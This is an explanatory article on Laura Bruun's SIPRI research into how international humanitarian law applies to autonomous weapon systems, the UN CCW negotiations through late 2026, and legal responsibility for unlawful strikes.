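# Laura Bruun on autonomous weapons and international humanitarian law

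## Laura Bruun, the rules of war and the UN talks on autonomous weapons

Laura Bruun is a senior researcher in the Governance of AI Programme at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), an independent institute that has studied conflict and arms control since 1966. She studies how autonomous weapons and other military uses of AI affect compliance with international humanitarian law (IHL), which limits how parties to an armed conflict may fight and protects people who are not, or are no longer, fighting. According to Just Security's profile *Laura Bruun*, she previously monitored and assessed reports of civilian casualties from US and Russian airstrikes in Syria and Iraq for Airwars, a British non-governmental organisation. Since 2021 she has co-written a series of SIPRI reports, mostly with Vincent Boulanin, Marta Bo and Netta Goussac. She also writes for the blog of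 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva organisation that works to uphold IHL. The ICRC's contributor page *Laura Bruun* lists four posts between November 2021 and May 2026.

States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2013 under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty whose protocols ban or restrict particular weapons, such as blinding lasers. Since 2017 a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) has led the talks. Governments agree that IHL governs these weapons but disagree about what it requires of the people who build and use them. Most of Bruun's work describes that disagreement.

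### What makes a weapon autonomous

Under SIPRI's working definition, from *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac, 2021), a weapon is an autonomous weapon system (AWS) if, after someone has switched it on, it can find and choose its own targets and use force against them with no further human input. The GGE's mandate refers to *lethal* autonomous weapon systems (LAWS). Boulanin and colleagues omit "lethal", as the ICRC and several states do, because whether a weapon kills depends on how people use it, and a weapon can do unlawful harm without killing anyone.

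The definition depends on which tasks a machine performs by itself. A drone that takes off, navigates and lands by itself is not an AWS if a pilot picks each target and releases each missile, while a much simpler machine that finds and strikes targets unaided is one.

Suppose a unit launches a drone that circles over a section of the front for six hours and dives on any radar whose signal matches a stored pattern. That pattern is a target profile, a preprogrammed description that the weapon's sensors and software compare with what they detect. The commander has chosen a type of target but not a specific radar. A radar switching on sets off the strike, so the surroundings partly trigger the use of force. The commander may have made the decision hours earlier, based on assumptions about what would be in the area. An operator may be watching and may be able to override the drone, but it needs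 no human input to strike.

Boulanin and colleagues conclude that the people who configure and deploy an AWS will not necessarily know exactly what it will strike, or where, when and in what circumstances. This matters legally because the targeting rules were written for people who have that knowledge or can get it. The features that create this uncertainty also make AWS attractive to militaries, because the weapons work where an enemy has jammed communications and react faster than a person can.

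### The rules that a user has to satisfy

Most of the relevant rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Several military powers have never joined it, including the United States, Israel, India and Türkiye. They are still bound by customary law, which arises from the general practice of states and contains many of the same rules. *Compliance with International Humanitarian Law* (Bruun, Bo and Goussac, 2023) pairs each treaty rule on the conduct of hostilities with its customary counterpart. The exact extent of the overlap is disputed, and the issue came up again in the 2026 talks.

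**Distinction** (Articles 48 and 51(2)) is the duty to distinguish civilians and civilian objects from combatants and military objectives, and to attack only the latter. A gunner may shell a tank but not the block of flats beside it. Article 41 also protects soldiers who are surrendering or are too badly wounded to fight. Under Article 52(2), an object is a military objective if it contributes effectively to military action and if destroying, capturing or neutralizing it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances ruling at the time. Judging the circumstances at the time is a problem for a preprogrammed weapon because, although a warship is always military by nature, other objects can change status. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then goes back to carrying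 civilians. A target profile that matched the bus while it carried soldiers would still match it afterwards.

The **ban on indiscriminate attacks** (Article 51(4)) covers three situations:

- An attack that nobody directs at a specific military objective, such as rockets fired into a town in the hope of hitting its garrison.
- An attack with a weapon that nobody *can* direct at a specific military objective, such as a missile so inaccurate that it can only be relied on to land somewhere in a city.
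- An attack whose effects the attacker cannot limit as IHL requires. A pathogen that spreads from soldiers to everyone else is the textbook case.

Article 51(5)(a) also classes as indiscriminate any bombardment that treats several clearly separate military objectives in a town as one. The phrase "specific military objective" is hard to apply to the radar-hunting drone, because its commander has specified only a type of target.

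**Proportionality** (Article 51(5)(b)) forbids an attack expected to cause civilian harm that is excessive relative to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Destroying a major ammunition depot may justify a risk to the few civilians who live nearby, but destroying one army lorry parked outside a crowded clinic will not justify the risk to the people inside. The rule gives no formula for comparing lives with military advantage, so someone has to weigh them. It judges an attack by the harm and advantage the attacker could expect when deciding, so an attack that turns out badly can still be lawful.

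**Precautions in attack** (Article 57) are the practical steps that support the other rules. Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose means and methods that avoid or at least minimize civilian harm, and refrain from an attack likely to be disproportionate. They must also cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes clear that the target is not military or that the civilian harm would be excessive. A pilot who arrives over a supposed arms store and sees families queuing for food must break off the attack. If the attacker is a drone out of radio contact, nobody may be able to see the queue, and the unit's compliance then depends on what it did before launch.

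The duty of **constant care** (Article 57(1)) is wider. It obliges armed forces to take care to spare civilians throughout their military operations, including when no attack is under way. For example, a commander exercises constant care by routing a tank column around a village when children are walking to school.

**Legal review** (Article 36) applies earliest. A state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. An air force buying the radar-hunting drone would have lawyers and engineers examine how it tells one emitter from another before any unit received it. The Article does not specify when a software update turns a reviewed weapon into a new one.

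### How the GGE works and what it settled in 2019

The talks began with informal meetings of experts, which CCW parties held in 2014, 2015 and 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The parties' 2016 review conference then set up the GGE. The CCW Meeting of the High Contracting Parties' *Final report* (2025) describes the group as "open-ended", which means that any party may send a delegation, so it is not the small panel of specialists its name suggests. UN agencies, the ICRC, academics and campaign groups also take part. From 2024 to 2026 the group met in Geneva for ten days a year.

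It decides by consensus, as do the meetings of the treaty's 128 parties, to which it reports. Any one state can therefore block a text. This procedure has kept Russia, the United States, China and India in the same talks as the states that want a ban, but it has also slowed the talks. The 2025 annual meeting of the parties lasted 31 minutes and skipped its general debate, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*.

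In 2019 the group agreed on 11 guiding principles. The two most legally important are that IHL continues to apply fully to all weapon systems, including any future lethal autonomous ones, and that humans retain responsibility for decisions to use such weapons, because nobody can transfer accountability to a machine. Others cover a responsible chain of command, the review of new weapons, risk assessment and safeguards against theft by terrorist groups. The principles are political commitments and are not legally binding. They leave open what the group calls the "type and degree of human–machine interaction", meaning how, and how closely, people must judge, control and supervise the weapon throughout its development and use.

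Since then most proposals have followed a "two-track" approach. States would prohibit some AWS, typically those that nobody could use in compliance with IHL, and regulate the rest through requirements such as testing, training or limits on where and for how long a weapon may operate. Almost any delegation can accept this scheme in outline, because so much depends on which weapons would be prohibited. If the ban covers only weapons that are already unlawful, a new instrument would clarify the law without adding new limits. The ICRC went further in its August 2026 working paper. It asked for a ban on AWS that target people directly, arguing that it is hard to imagine realistic situations in which such weapons would not seriously risk violations. Those at risk included wounded and surrendering soldiers as well as civilians. It also wanted states to restrict the remaining AWS to targets that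 are military objectives by nature, which would exclude cases like the bus.

### Where the talks stood at the end of 2026

From 2024 the group worked on a "rolling text" that its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, drafted and revised. Its mandate was to formulate by consensus a set of elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", that is, without deciding whether it would be a treaty. The group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026. In den Bosch presented the report to the review conference's preparatory committee and, according to the automatic transcript of the UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, listed its contents: a characterization of LAWS, an affirmation that IHL applies together with related prohibitions, a requirement of control and human judgement, measures to reduce risk throughout the weapon's life cycle, and provisions on responsibility.

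The group had failed for a decade to agree on a characterization. The CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025) characterized LAWS as combinations of weapons and other technology that "can identify, select, and engage a target, without intervention by a human operator", which is close to SIPRI's working definition. On the last day, the chair explained for the record how delegations should read the final version, and a second UN transcript preserves his remarks. He said the characterization depends on what a system can do, whatever its designers built it for. He also distinguished two ways of choosing targets in advance. Personnel may select a specific group themselves, such as a formation they have identified, or they may give the system a class of targets and let it determine which objects in that class to engage. A system used in the second way stays within the characterization, which would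 therefore cover the radar-hunting drone.

The text lost a good deal on the way to consensus. Austria complained that a few delegations had brought "partly fundamental changes" at the last minute and that important paragraphs were gone. Panama regretted the loss of practical guidance on how to apply human judgement and control. After three years of drafting, France and the United States agreed that part of the basic legal analysis was still missing. France said more work was needed on issues including legal reviews of modified systems and limits on a system's ability to alter its own mission parameters. The United States praised the report warmly but also wanted more time on when and how states should review modifications, and on how existing IHL rules apply to the use of these weapons.

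Türkiye gave the text the narrowest reading. Its delegate said that the word "must" in the elements reflects only obligations each state already has, noted that Türkiye is not a party to Additional Protocol I, and declined to accept the formulations as settled customary law. Türkiye read the references to control and human judgement as creating no standard beyond existing IHL and not requiring constant direct control of a weapon. Under that reading, the text gives less guidance than its wording suggests, at least for Türkiye.

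The report went to the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, which met in Geneva from 16 November 2026. The positions were by then familiar:

- A large group wanted to start negotiating a legally binding instrument. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted its members in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed the negotiations, and South Africa had called for a clear negotiating mandate in September.
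- Switzerland shared the goal of a binding instrument but was open to combining binding and political elements. France could accept a negotiating mandate and offered to settle for whatever would command consensus.
- Russia saw no convincing argument for new restrictions, claimed humanitarian advantages for autonomous weapons, and held that each state should decide what form human control takes. The United States and Israel also opposed a commitment to binding rules.
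- India wanted time for further structured deliberation and warned against stigmatizing the technology. China said only that it expected a mutually acceptable mandate by consensus.

The conference ended after four in the morning on Saturday 21 November. States agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Reuters' *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026) reported that it remains unclear whether the accord will be binding, and attributed the weakened outcome to Russian opposition. Russian objections to the rules of procedure had also forced some formal meetings to be cancelled.

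The Swiss government, whose ambassador Julien Thöni chaired the conference, welcomed the mandate to begin drafting an instrument (release reproduced in Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). Stop Killer Robots called the mandate watered down. Both descriptions are fair, because moving from "elements" to an instrument is a real step, but the states that opposed a treaty in 2013 have still not agreed to one. For at least two more years, the binding law on autonomous weapons will be mostly the law that already exists, so disagreement about its meaning matters more than it would if a treaty were close.

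The UN General Assembly, which can act by majority vote, is another possible route. It has taken up the subject alongside the CCW, with a report by the Secretary-General and informal consultations in New York in May 2025. Secretary-General António Guterres had hoped for a legally binding agreement in 2026, and after the November conference some observers told Reuters that states should be ready to consider a process outside the CCW. But the main military powers might not take part. Russia, India, South Korea and South Africa all warned in September against moving or duplicating the talks. South Africa objected despite strongly wanting a negotiation. A treaty adopted without the main military powers could still set a standard, but it would not bind the states most likely to field these weapons.

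### How SIPRI's work reaches the delegates

SIPRI has followed the CCW debate since it began and writes its reports on AWS and IHL for the participants. In the preface to the 2021 study, it recommends the work primarily to government decision makers and experts, describes it as a mapping exercise rather than legal advice, and offers states a list of legal questions to answer for themselves. That choice shapes everything Bruun has co-written on the subject. Russian and Austrian delegates can both use a map of positions, but such a map rarely identifies either side's position as wrong.

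The reports draw on states' submissions to the GGE and on expert meetings. The 2021 report used a series of online discussions held in June 2020. For the 2023 report, SIPRI brought 27 legal experts from states, international organisations and academia to Stockholm on 10 and 11 November 2022. They met under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants use what they hear but not reveal who said it, so lawyers who work for governments can speak more freely. When Bruun and her colleagues report that participants disagreed, readers therefore cannot tell who held which view, although the acknowledgements name the experts. Bruun and her colleagues also note that space was limited, that some smaller governments could not spare a legal adviser, and that the discussion was in English.

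Governments fund much of this work. The Dutch, Swedish and Swiss foreign ministries funded the 2021 project, and the British foreign ministry funded the 2023 one. Britain had an interest in the topic because it had proposed in March 2022 that the GGE produce a document on how IHL applies to these weapons. The authors take sole responsibility for the content of both reports, and nothing in them suggests that a funder dictated a conclusion, but SIPRI studies questions that its funders wanted studied.

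Bruun's own appearances on the public record are few, and they cluster in 2025:

- On 5 March 2025 she led the panel at a SIPRI side event during the GGE's first session of the year, on bias in autonomous weapons, as SIPRI (2025) reported.
- On 12 May 2025 she spoke for SIPRI at the New York consultations. Her name is on the speakers' list in Reaching Critical Will's *Statements to the 2025 Informal Consultations on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025).
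- From 1 to 5 September 2025 she monitored the GGE's second session with two colleagues, according to SIPRI.
- On 27 October 2025 she helped present SIPRI's findings on bias in military AI at an event that SIPRI organised with Germany's UN mission, alongside the General Assembly committee that deals with disarmament.

SIPRI returned to the GGE on 3 March 2026 with an event on military procurement, held jointly with Canada's defence department. The people SIPRI pictured there were Goussac and Boulanin.

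All this shows access to delegates, but not that any delegation changed its position. The closest thing to a sign of influence is the use of scenarios. Bruun, Bo and Goussac's main recommendation in 2023 was that states test the rules of IHL against specific scenarios, and delegates could attend four workshops that did this during the GGE's final session in 2026. But UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, organised the workshops, and the programme published by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) credits the scenarios to UNIDIR's compendium without mentioning SIPRI. Military lawyers have long trained on scenarios, so the two institutes could easily have arrived at the idea separately.

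## What the law permits, prohibits and requires

The 11 guiding principles of 2019 committed states to applying IHL to autonomous weapons but did not specify what a user must do to comply. In 2021, Boulanin and colleagues argued that an armed force can respect IHL when using such a weapon only if people can do three things: reliably foresee whether its effects would break the law; administer its operation, which means keeping it within the bounds of distinction, proportionality and precautions; and trace what it did back to particular people afterwards. They inferred these conditions from the rules, since no treaty lists them, and qualified them with "arguably".

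Several things can prevent people from foreseeing what an autonomous weapon will do. Its design may make its behaviour unpredictable, for example if it goes on learning after launch. The developer may have tested it too little. Or a commander may send a well-tested weapon into surroundings that change too fast for anyone to predict what it will encounter.

Boulanin and colleagues sort the unresolved questions into four dimensions: personal (who), material (what), temporal (when) and geographical (where). For the radar-hunting drone, the personal question is whether the duty to comply rests on the launching officer alone or on several people in the chain of command. The material question is which legal judgements, if any, software may perform. The temporal question is how long an assessment made before launch stays valid, and the geographical question is how far the drone may fly and over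 what kind of ground. The answers affect one another, since a two-hour-old assessment may still be valid over open sea but not over a market town.

### Does IHL regulate results or decisions?

States disagree about whether international humanitarian law would let an army leave the choice of target to a weapon that could distinguish soldiers from civilians more reliably than any human can.

On one reading, IHL regulates only effects, so an armed force may combine people and machines however it likes if the results are lawful. Boulanin and colleagues cite Israeli, Russian and US submissions as examples. In a 2020 paper, Russia counted an operator's "ethical, religious or moral attitudes" among the sources of human error that autonomous weapons remove. On the other reading, IHL also regulates how people reach a decision, so humans must make the evaluations themselves, however good the machine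 is. Boulanin and colleagues attribute this view to papers by Switzerland and by Venezuela for the Non-Aligned Movement. They place Germany, Australia and Britain in between, as holding that only people bear the legal duties but that people may, and perhaps should, rely on machines where this reduces unlawful harm.

For now the two readings often lead to similar precautions, because recognition software makes mistakes and under both readings the user is expected to foresee unlawful effects. As the technology improves, human supervision could end if IHL regulates only effects, since it would no longer be needed to compensate for the software's weaknesses, but it would have to stay if IHL requires human judgement. The 2019 principle that humans retain responsibility does not settle which reading is correct, because a person can be responsible for a judgement that software carried out.

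### How much a user may leave to the machine

In 2023 Bruun and colleagues addressed the dispute by asking three narrower questions: what IHL permits, prohibits and requires. They drew on states' submissions to the GGE and on the 2022 workshop in Stockholm, so the agreement they report is among the states that made submissions and the lawyers who attended the workshop.

They found no treaty or customary rule that stops people from using autonomous functions to inform, support or carry out parts of a targeting decision. Participants still thought that IHL limits this reliance, and they gave four reasons:

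- Some rules address people. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, for instance, places duties on "those who plan or decide upon an attack".
- Nobody can transfer accountability to a machine.
- Some rules call for judgements in context that arguably do not translate into technical indicators, such as whether a civilian is taking a direct part in hostilities or whether expected harm is excessive.
- Unlimited reliance would contravene the Martens Clause, which protects people in cases that no treaty covers by appealing to "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience".

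These reasons differ in how much they rule out. An officer who programs a weapon at dawn for a strike at noon has planned the attack and can be held responsible for it, which satisfies the first two. The need for judgement in context limits the delay between programming and strike, because a judgement about circumstances becomes outdated when they change. The Martens Clause could in principle exclude machine decisions altogether, but states and experts dispute whether it is a source of law or only moral guidance.

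The United States and the United Kingdom reply that, if the technology and circumstances allow, people can exercise their judgement well before the weapon engages a target. On this view, the targeting rules permit heavy reliance on autonomous functions as long as decisions reflect human agency and humans remain accountable. Some states add that a user does not have to stay in control between activating the weapon and the strike. A few states and experts also expect technology to improve compliance with the law, for example through software that shows a commander what information about a target is missing.

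Several participants saw a difficulty in the fact that somebody has to put a number on both civilian harm and military advantage before software can compare them. Bruun and colleagues add that those who defend making judgements early still need to explain when a judgement would be too early.

Workshop participants paid particular attention to the rule that an attacker must presume civilian status in case of doubt. An engineer could encode something like doubt, for example by making the weapon hold fire below a set confidence score. Most accepted such code as an extra safeguard but not as a replacement for a person's evaluation.

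Bruun and colleagues want states to specify whether the limits they see are legal or technical. A government that objects only because current software cannot recognise surrender will have no objection once software can, while one that believes a person must make the judgement will object even to a perfect machine. Both can call for "human control", so states that agree on a text using that phrase may find that they disagree when the technology improves.

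### What counts as indiscriminate

The ban on indiscriminate attacks applies both to a weapon's design and to its use. Several experts at the workshop thought the rule on use is the more important constraint, since an AWS's behaviour depends so much on its surroundings.

Lawyers have traditionally taken "a specific military objective" to mean one person or object that the attacker has identified. A commander who launches a weapon against any enemy tank in a valley has not identified a particular tank. Some participants think the phrase can also cover a class of objectives. The United States likewise accepts that a commander may activate a weapon without knowing of the particular targets, provided the weapon attacks only targets that fit its target profile within a set area.

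Others pointed to Article 51(5)(a), which forbids attackers to treat clearly separate objectives as one. On this reading, IHL might prohibit a weapon programmed to strike several distinct targets in one mission. But the Article concerns bombardment in towns, villages and similar concentrations of civilians, so the argument is stronger for a weapon that hunts tanks in a city than for one that hunts them in a desert. The GGE chair's closing remarks in 2026 put weapons aimed at a class of targets within the characterization of LAWS, but this does not settle whether such an attack is lawful.

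Participants found it easier to agree about weapons that are "predictably unpredictable", such as one that attacks everything that moves. They thought IHL prohibits these weapons, but it sets no general standard of predictability. They were divided on whether a user has to foresee only what the weapon will strike, or also when and where.

Workshop participants also disagreed about weapons that continue to learn after deployment. At least a handful considered them indiscriminate by nature, because users cannot assess a system that changes its own parameters in the field. A few replied that self-learning could make a weapon more reliable if testing and review had covered that capability.

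Opinion looked firmer in January 2024, when SIPRI asked another group of experts to assess hypothetical weapons. Bruun (2024), in *Towards a Two-Tiered Approach to Regulation of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, reports broad agreement that learning after activation is unacceptable in any context if the weapon uses it to recognise targets. Participants were split about evenly over machine learning that stops before deployment, even though it raised the hypothetical weapon's accuracy from 85 to 95 per cent. Four of the 22 experts had also attended the 2022 workshop, and a fifth, Goussac, had co-written the 2023 report.

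The type of target matters as well. A user can judge a tank's status early, but a pick-up truck that is military only because of how it is used can lose that status while the weapon is in the air, like the ICRC's bus. Most of the 2024 participants tolerated a munition that searches for tanks for up to two hours, out of radio contact, in an area free of civilians. More than half wanted to rule out AWS attacks on objects that are military only by use, such as pick-ups with gun turrets. The others preferred strict limits on the area, duration and scale of such attacks, and some argued that an AWS might be the better option, depending on the alternatives.

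### What a user has to know and do

Participants in the 2022 workshop thought that anyone who uses an AWS should know at least six things:

- which categories of people or objects it could strike in its period and area of operation;
- what will influence whether and when it strikes;
- what in the environment could affect how it functions;
- how and when the user can interact with it;
- the facts that bear on whether the proposed attack is lawful;
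- the risk of errors, malfunctions and mistaken identification.

Several participants thought it neither practical nor legally necessary for users to understand the programming in depth.

The list does not specify how certain the user must be. States seem to agree that IHL does not require complete certainty. Commanders must decide in good faith on the information reasonably available to them. Yet according to the ICRC's 1987 commentary on Additional Protocol I, a commander with even slight doubt about a target must seek more information. States and participants have suggested that AWS users should be "reasonably certain" of the effects or have "sufficient assurance" of them, but neither phrase has a defined measure.

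Each new attack requires a new legal assessment, so the point at which an attack begins also matters. Additional Protocol I defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary but does not specify when one begins. The United States considers that merely activating a weapon might not be an attack and that a single firing might be only part of one. Some workshop participants answered that "every shot is an attack".

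In 2021, Boulanin and colleagues explored two tests for when an attack begins. Under the first, it begins when a person or object comes into direct danger, which could be as early as the moment the weapon starts comparing sensor data with its target profile. The second looks for the act that triggers the attack. The CCW's protocol on mines treats laying a mine as using it, and for most AWS the closest equivalent is activation. Suppose a drone destroys five radars in one flight. If the whole flight is one attack, a single assessment before launch may cover all five strikes. If every shot is an attack, the user must make five assessments, including some for targets nobody knew about at launch.

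Some states infer from the duty to cancel or suspend an unlawful attack that a person must be involved in real time while the weapon applies force. The ICRC wants every design to allow intervention and deactivation. Germany has argued that IHL does not require physical control at all times. In its view, users need only sufficient assurance that the weapon will behave foreseeably and lawfully, and the weapon may deactivate itself if necessary.

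Under the treaty, the duty to cancel an attack arises when the problem "becomes apparent", which cannot happen for a user who has no view of the target. Lawyers could conclude either that such a user has no duty to cancel or that a state may not put its users in that position.

A user can cancel an attack only if the engineers have made it possible. Participants generally accepted that the duty to take precautions in attack does not, on its face, govern how a state develops a weapon. Some still argued that developers must preserve the user's ability to cancel, especially given the wider duty of constant care. Others regarded a fail-safe as simply a characteristic that a commander weighs when choosing a weapon. On that view, an AWS that nobody can recall may still be lawful in limited circumstances.

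### Why the same weapon can be lawful in one place and unlawful in another

The following figures are illustrative and do not come from SIPRI. An anti-tank AWS misses 5 per cent of the tanks it examines and mistakes 5 per cent of civilian vehicles for tanks. In a district with 10 tanks and 190 civilian vehicles, it selects on average 9.5 tanks (95 per cent of 10) and 9.5 civilian vehicles (5 per cent of 190), so half its selections are wrong. In an area with 10 tanks and only 2 civilian vehicles, the same weapon selects on average 9.5 tanks and 0.1 civilian vehicles, so about one selection in a hundred is wrong. With *T* tanks and *C* civilian vehicles, the expected number of wrong selections as a share of the expected total is 0.05*C* / (0.05*C* + 0.95*T*).

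The experts at the 2024 exercise thought that an accuracy rate of 50 per cent or lower would probably make a weapon indiscriminate wherever it was used. The weapon in the illustration classifies 95 per cent of vehicles correctly, but in traffic half the vehicles it picks are civilian. A reviewer could not tell this from the test score alone.

Error rates also change with the surroundings. SIPRI's hypothetical tank hunter recognised targets with 85 per cent accuracy in open terrain and clear weather, but 65 per cent in cluttered environments. A low expected error does not by itself make an attack lawful. The user needs good grounds to believe that the number of civilian vehicles will not rise from two to twenty while the weapon is searching, and still has to satisfy the rules on proportionality and precautions.

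Bruun and colleagues call this the "context dependency problem". When somebody asks in the abstract whether an AWS is lawful, a delegate can truthfully answer that it depends on the context, and the discussion stops there. They therefore recommend that states work through scenarios, varying the weapon, the target and the environment, and compare their answers.

### Scenarios, prohibitions and flexibility

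SIPRI followed its own advice with the exercise in January 2024. Bruun judged the format useful, though she was judging SIPRI's own exercise. Every participant rejected a munition that would pick out civilians taking part in hostilities by whether they carried a weapon and had an "offensive posture". Most also found a scenario problematic, if not impermissible, when it combined more than one source of unpredictability, such as machine-learned target recognition and the possible presence of civilians. But participants split equally over a weapon for attacking soldiers in trenches, and they agreed on few limits that would hold in every context.

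Bruun also records drawbacks. Scenario exercises favour delegations with staff to prepare for them. Most participants were IHL lawyers, who often mentioned ethical concerns but rarely explained them. Some people also fear that debating limits on a weapon makes the weapon seem acceptable.

That fear matters most to those who want prohibitions now. Days before the November review conference, Human Rights Watch warned in *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) that failing to act decisively would leave civilians "dangerously exposed". The ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2026), a statement from the conference's third day, called on governments to act without delay so that people keep meaningful control when armies use force.

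Neither organisation was responding to SIPRI, but their urgency implies an objection to more scenarios. States have discussed these weapons for over a decade, and an exercise that ends by identifying where they disagree gives opponents of a treaty another reason to wait. The ICRC already seeks a ban on AWS that target people, and the trench scenario suggests that more detail will not settle whether to ban them. Both sides had the same facts about the weapon but still disagreed about how much risk to wounded and surrendering soldiers the law allows.

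In 2023, however, Bruun and colleagues reported that some governments saw the open wording of the rules as necessary flexibility. In 2026 Russia and Türkiye defended a similar freedom less directly. Russia held that each state should decide what form human control takes, and Türkiye read the GGE's text as adding no standard beyond existing IHL. The tank example supports part of their case, because a single accuracy threshold for all AWS could be too lax in heavy traffic and too strict in an empty valley.

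But a rule can be clear without setting a number. Bruun points to the CCW's protocol on incendiary weapons, which forbids attacks with air-delivered incendiaries on a military objective inside a concentration of civilians. That rule bans a weapon only in particular surroundings. Scenarios could help states find similar rules for AWS, and some of the 2024 participants named one: where civilians may be present, no attacks on objects that are military only because of how they are used. Such a rule would prohibit using an AWS against armed pick-ups on a road that civilians share, but would not restrict its use against tanks in an unpopulated combat zone. A government could still refuse the rule, but it would need a stronger objection than that everything depends on context.

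## Who answers when an autonomous weapon breaks the law

The GGE agreed in 2019 that humans must answer for autonomous weapons, but it has mostly debated what people should do before and during an attack. *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Bo, Bruun and Boulanin 2022) covers what happens after an unlawful attack: which state or person answers for it, under what rules, and how anyone would prove the case. Marta Bo, a scholar of international criminal law, was the lead author. The three drew on an online workshop with legal experts in February 2022 and on interviews with state representatives and academics.

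Bruun and her co-authors examined state responsibility, which makes a state liable for breaches of international law attributable to it, and individual criminal responsibility, which lets a court punish a person for a war crime. A single strike can give rise to both.

The following example is invented and does not come from SIPRI. An army at war sends a drone, without a radio link, to spend two hours searching a road for enemy troop carriers. After ninety minutes it strikes a bus and kills eleven civilians. A private company trained the recognition software, military lawyers reviewed the weapon, a commander approved the mission, and an operator entered the search area and launched the drone.

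### When the state is responsible

The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the conditions for state responsibility in 2001. Its articles are not binding, but lawyers widely regard them as reflecting customary law. Under the articles, a state is responsible for an act or omission that is attributable to it and breaches one of its obligations. They do not generally require fault, so a state can be responsible even if nobody meant to break the law, unless the rule it broke requires a particular state of mind.

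It is unclear whether the rule of distinction covers careless or mistaken attacks on civilians. Additional Protocol I provides that civilians "shall not be the object of attack". Some lawyers think this prohibits only deliberate attacks, in which case a commander whose drone hit buses has not breached the rule if they honestly expected it to hit troop carriers. Others think it also prohibits careless or mistaken attacks. The ban on indiscriminate attacks may cover some of these cases, because its wording is not limited to deliberate attacks. A commander who did not care whether the drone hit buses or troop carriers could breach that ban.

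Proportionality is little help if nobody expected civilians on the road, since it depends on the harm expected. The duty to take precautions looks more promising for the bus case. It requires those who plan an attack to do everything feasible to check for civilian traffic, whatever they intend.

The breach may also have happened years earlier. Bo and colleagues distinguish the fundamental rules on weapons and targeting from "facilitative" obligations, which exist to make compliance possible and apply in peacetime too. States must review new weapons, provide legal advisers to their forces, train soldiers in IHL, and investigate and punish grave breaches. An army that bought the drone without a legal review would have broken the law before anyone launched it, if its state is a party to Additional Protocol I. (The authors treat the review duty as the only one of these that is not also customary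 law.)

Such breaches are hard to establish. States have few if any agreed standards for an adequate review, and they do not have to publish their findings. Other states also rarely invoke responsibility for a missing review or poor training unless the failure is connected with a breach of the fundamental rules.

The conduct of the commander and the operator is easy to attribute to the state, because armed forces are organs of the state. The company's conduct counts as the state's only if the company acted on the state's instructions or under its direction or control, or if the state later adopts the conduct as its own. Otherwise the state may still answer for its own failure to review the software properly or to take reasonable steps against violations by private actors. A foreign government that supplied the drone could be responsible too if it knew the buyer would use it unlawfully, although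 lawyers dispute whether it must also have intended to help.

A state responsible for a breach must stop it, if it is continuing, and make full reparation. But the Commission's articles deal with claims by states, so under them the families of the bus passengers would depend on a government to take up their case.

### Accidents and violations

If an autonomous weapon hits civilians, the army using it will probably call the strike an accident. The United States has argued in the GGE that unintended harm to civilians from an accident or equipment malfunction "is not a violation of IHL as such". Switzerland holds that states remain legally responsible for unlawful acts by the autonomous weapons they employ, even when a malfunction is the cause. The two statements are compatible as worded, since Switzerland also refers to *unlawful* acts, but they differ in emphasis. In these statements, neither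 country specifies when a malfunction amounts to a breach.

For Bo and colleagues, much of the answer depends on how much care the people involved had to take. Some experts propose the standard of a reasonable commander, meaning what a reasonable person would have done in the circumstances with the information reasonably available. The bus case comes out differently as the facts change:

- Tests had shown that the software confuses buses with troop carriers at dusk, and the commander knew this but launched at dusk anyway. This looks like a failure to take precautions.
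- The procurement office had the same test results but never passed them on. The commander may have acted reasonably, while the state failed through somebody else.
- The drone had passed thorough tests in similar conditions, and a component failed in a way that nobody could have anticipated. This looks like an accident.

The authors suggest that engineers should list and classify possible failures during development, which would give investigators something to compare an incident with. They also cite "normal accident" theory, which holds that accidents are inevitable, given enough time, in complex systems whose parts depend closely on one another. A state that accepts this theory cannot easily treat every accident as a surprise, because it can foresee that some missions will go wrong and prepare for them, even if it does not know which ones.

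### When a person has committed a war crime

In a criminal case, a prosecutor must prove a material element, which is the prohibited conduct and sometimes its result, and a mental element, which is the accused person's state of mind. The two main treaties define both elements differently. Under Additional Protocol I, an attack on civilians is a war crime if the attacker acted "wilfully" and the attack caused death or injury. The Rome Statute, which governs the International Criminal Court (ICC), requires that the attacker "intentionally" directed an attack at civilians, whether or not it harmed anyone.

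For the commander who approved the drone's mission, the outcome depends largely on what that person foresaw:

| The commander's state of mind | Additional Protocol I | Rome Statute |
|---|---|---|
| Wanted the drone to hit civilians | War crime | War crime |
| Was practically certain that it would | War crime | War crime |
| Foresaw a serious risk and took it | War crime according to the ICRC and international tribunals, but debated | Disputed |
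| Should have foreseen the risk but did not | Not a war crime | Not a war crime |
| Could not have foreseen the risk | Not a war crime | Not a war crime |

The dispute in the third row is over recklessness, which means knowingly taking an unjustifiable risk. Many scholars conclude that the Rome Statute generally excludes recklessness as a basis for liability. Some think the Statute may still cover *dolus eventualis*, a related concept in continental European law that applies when a person foresees a likely result and accepts it. National law can go further than either treaty, and some states punish certain war crimes committed through negligence.

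This old argument matters more for autonomous weapons because their users will often know that the software makes mistakes. If recklessness is enough for a conviction, courts must decide how large a known error rate a commander may accept. If it is not, a commander who launches the drone despite a substantial chance that it will hit a bus may have committed no crime under the Rome Statute.

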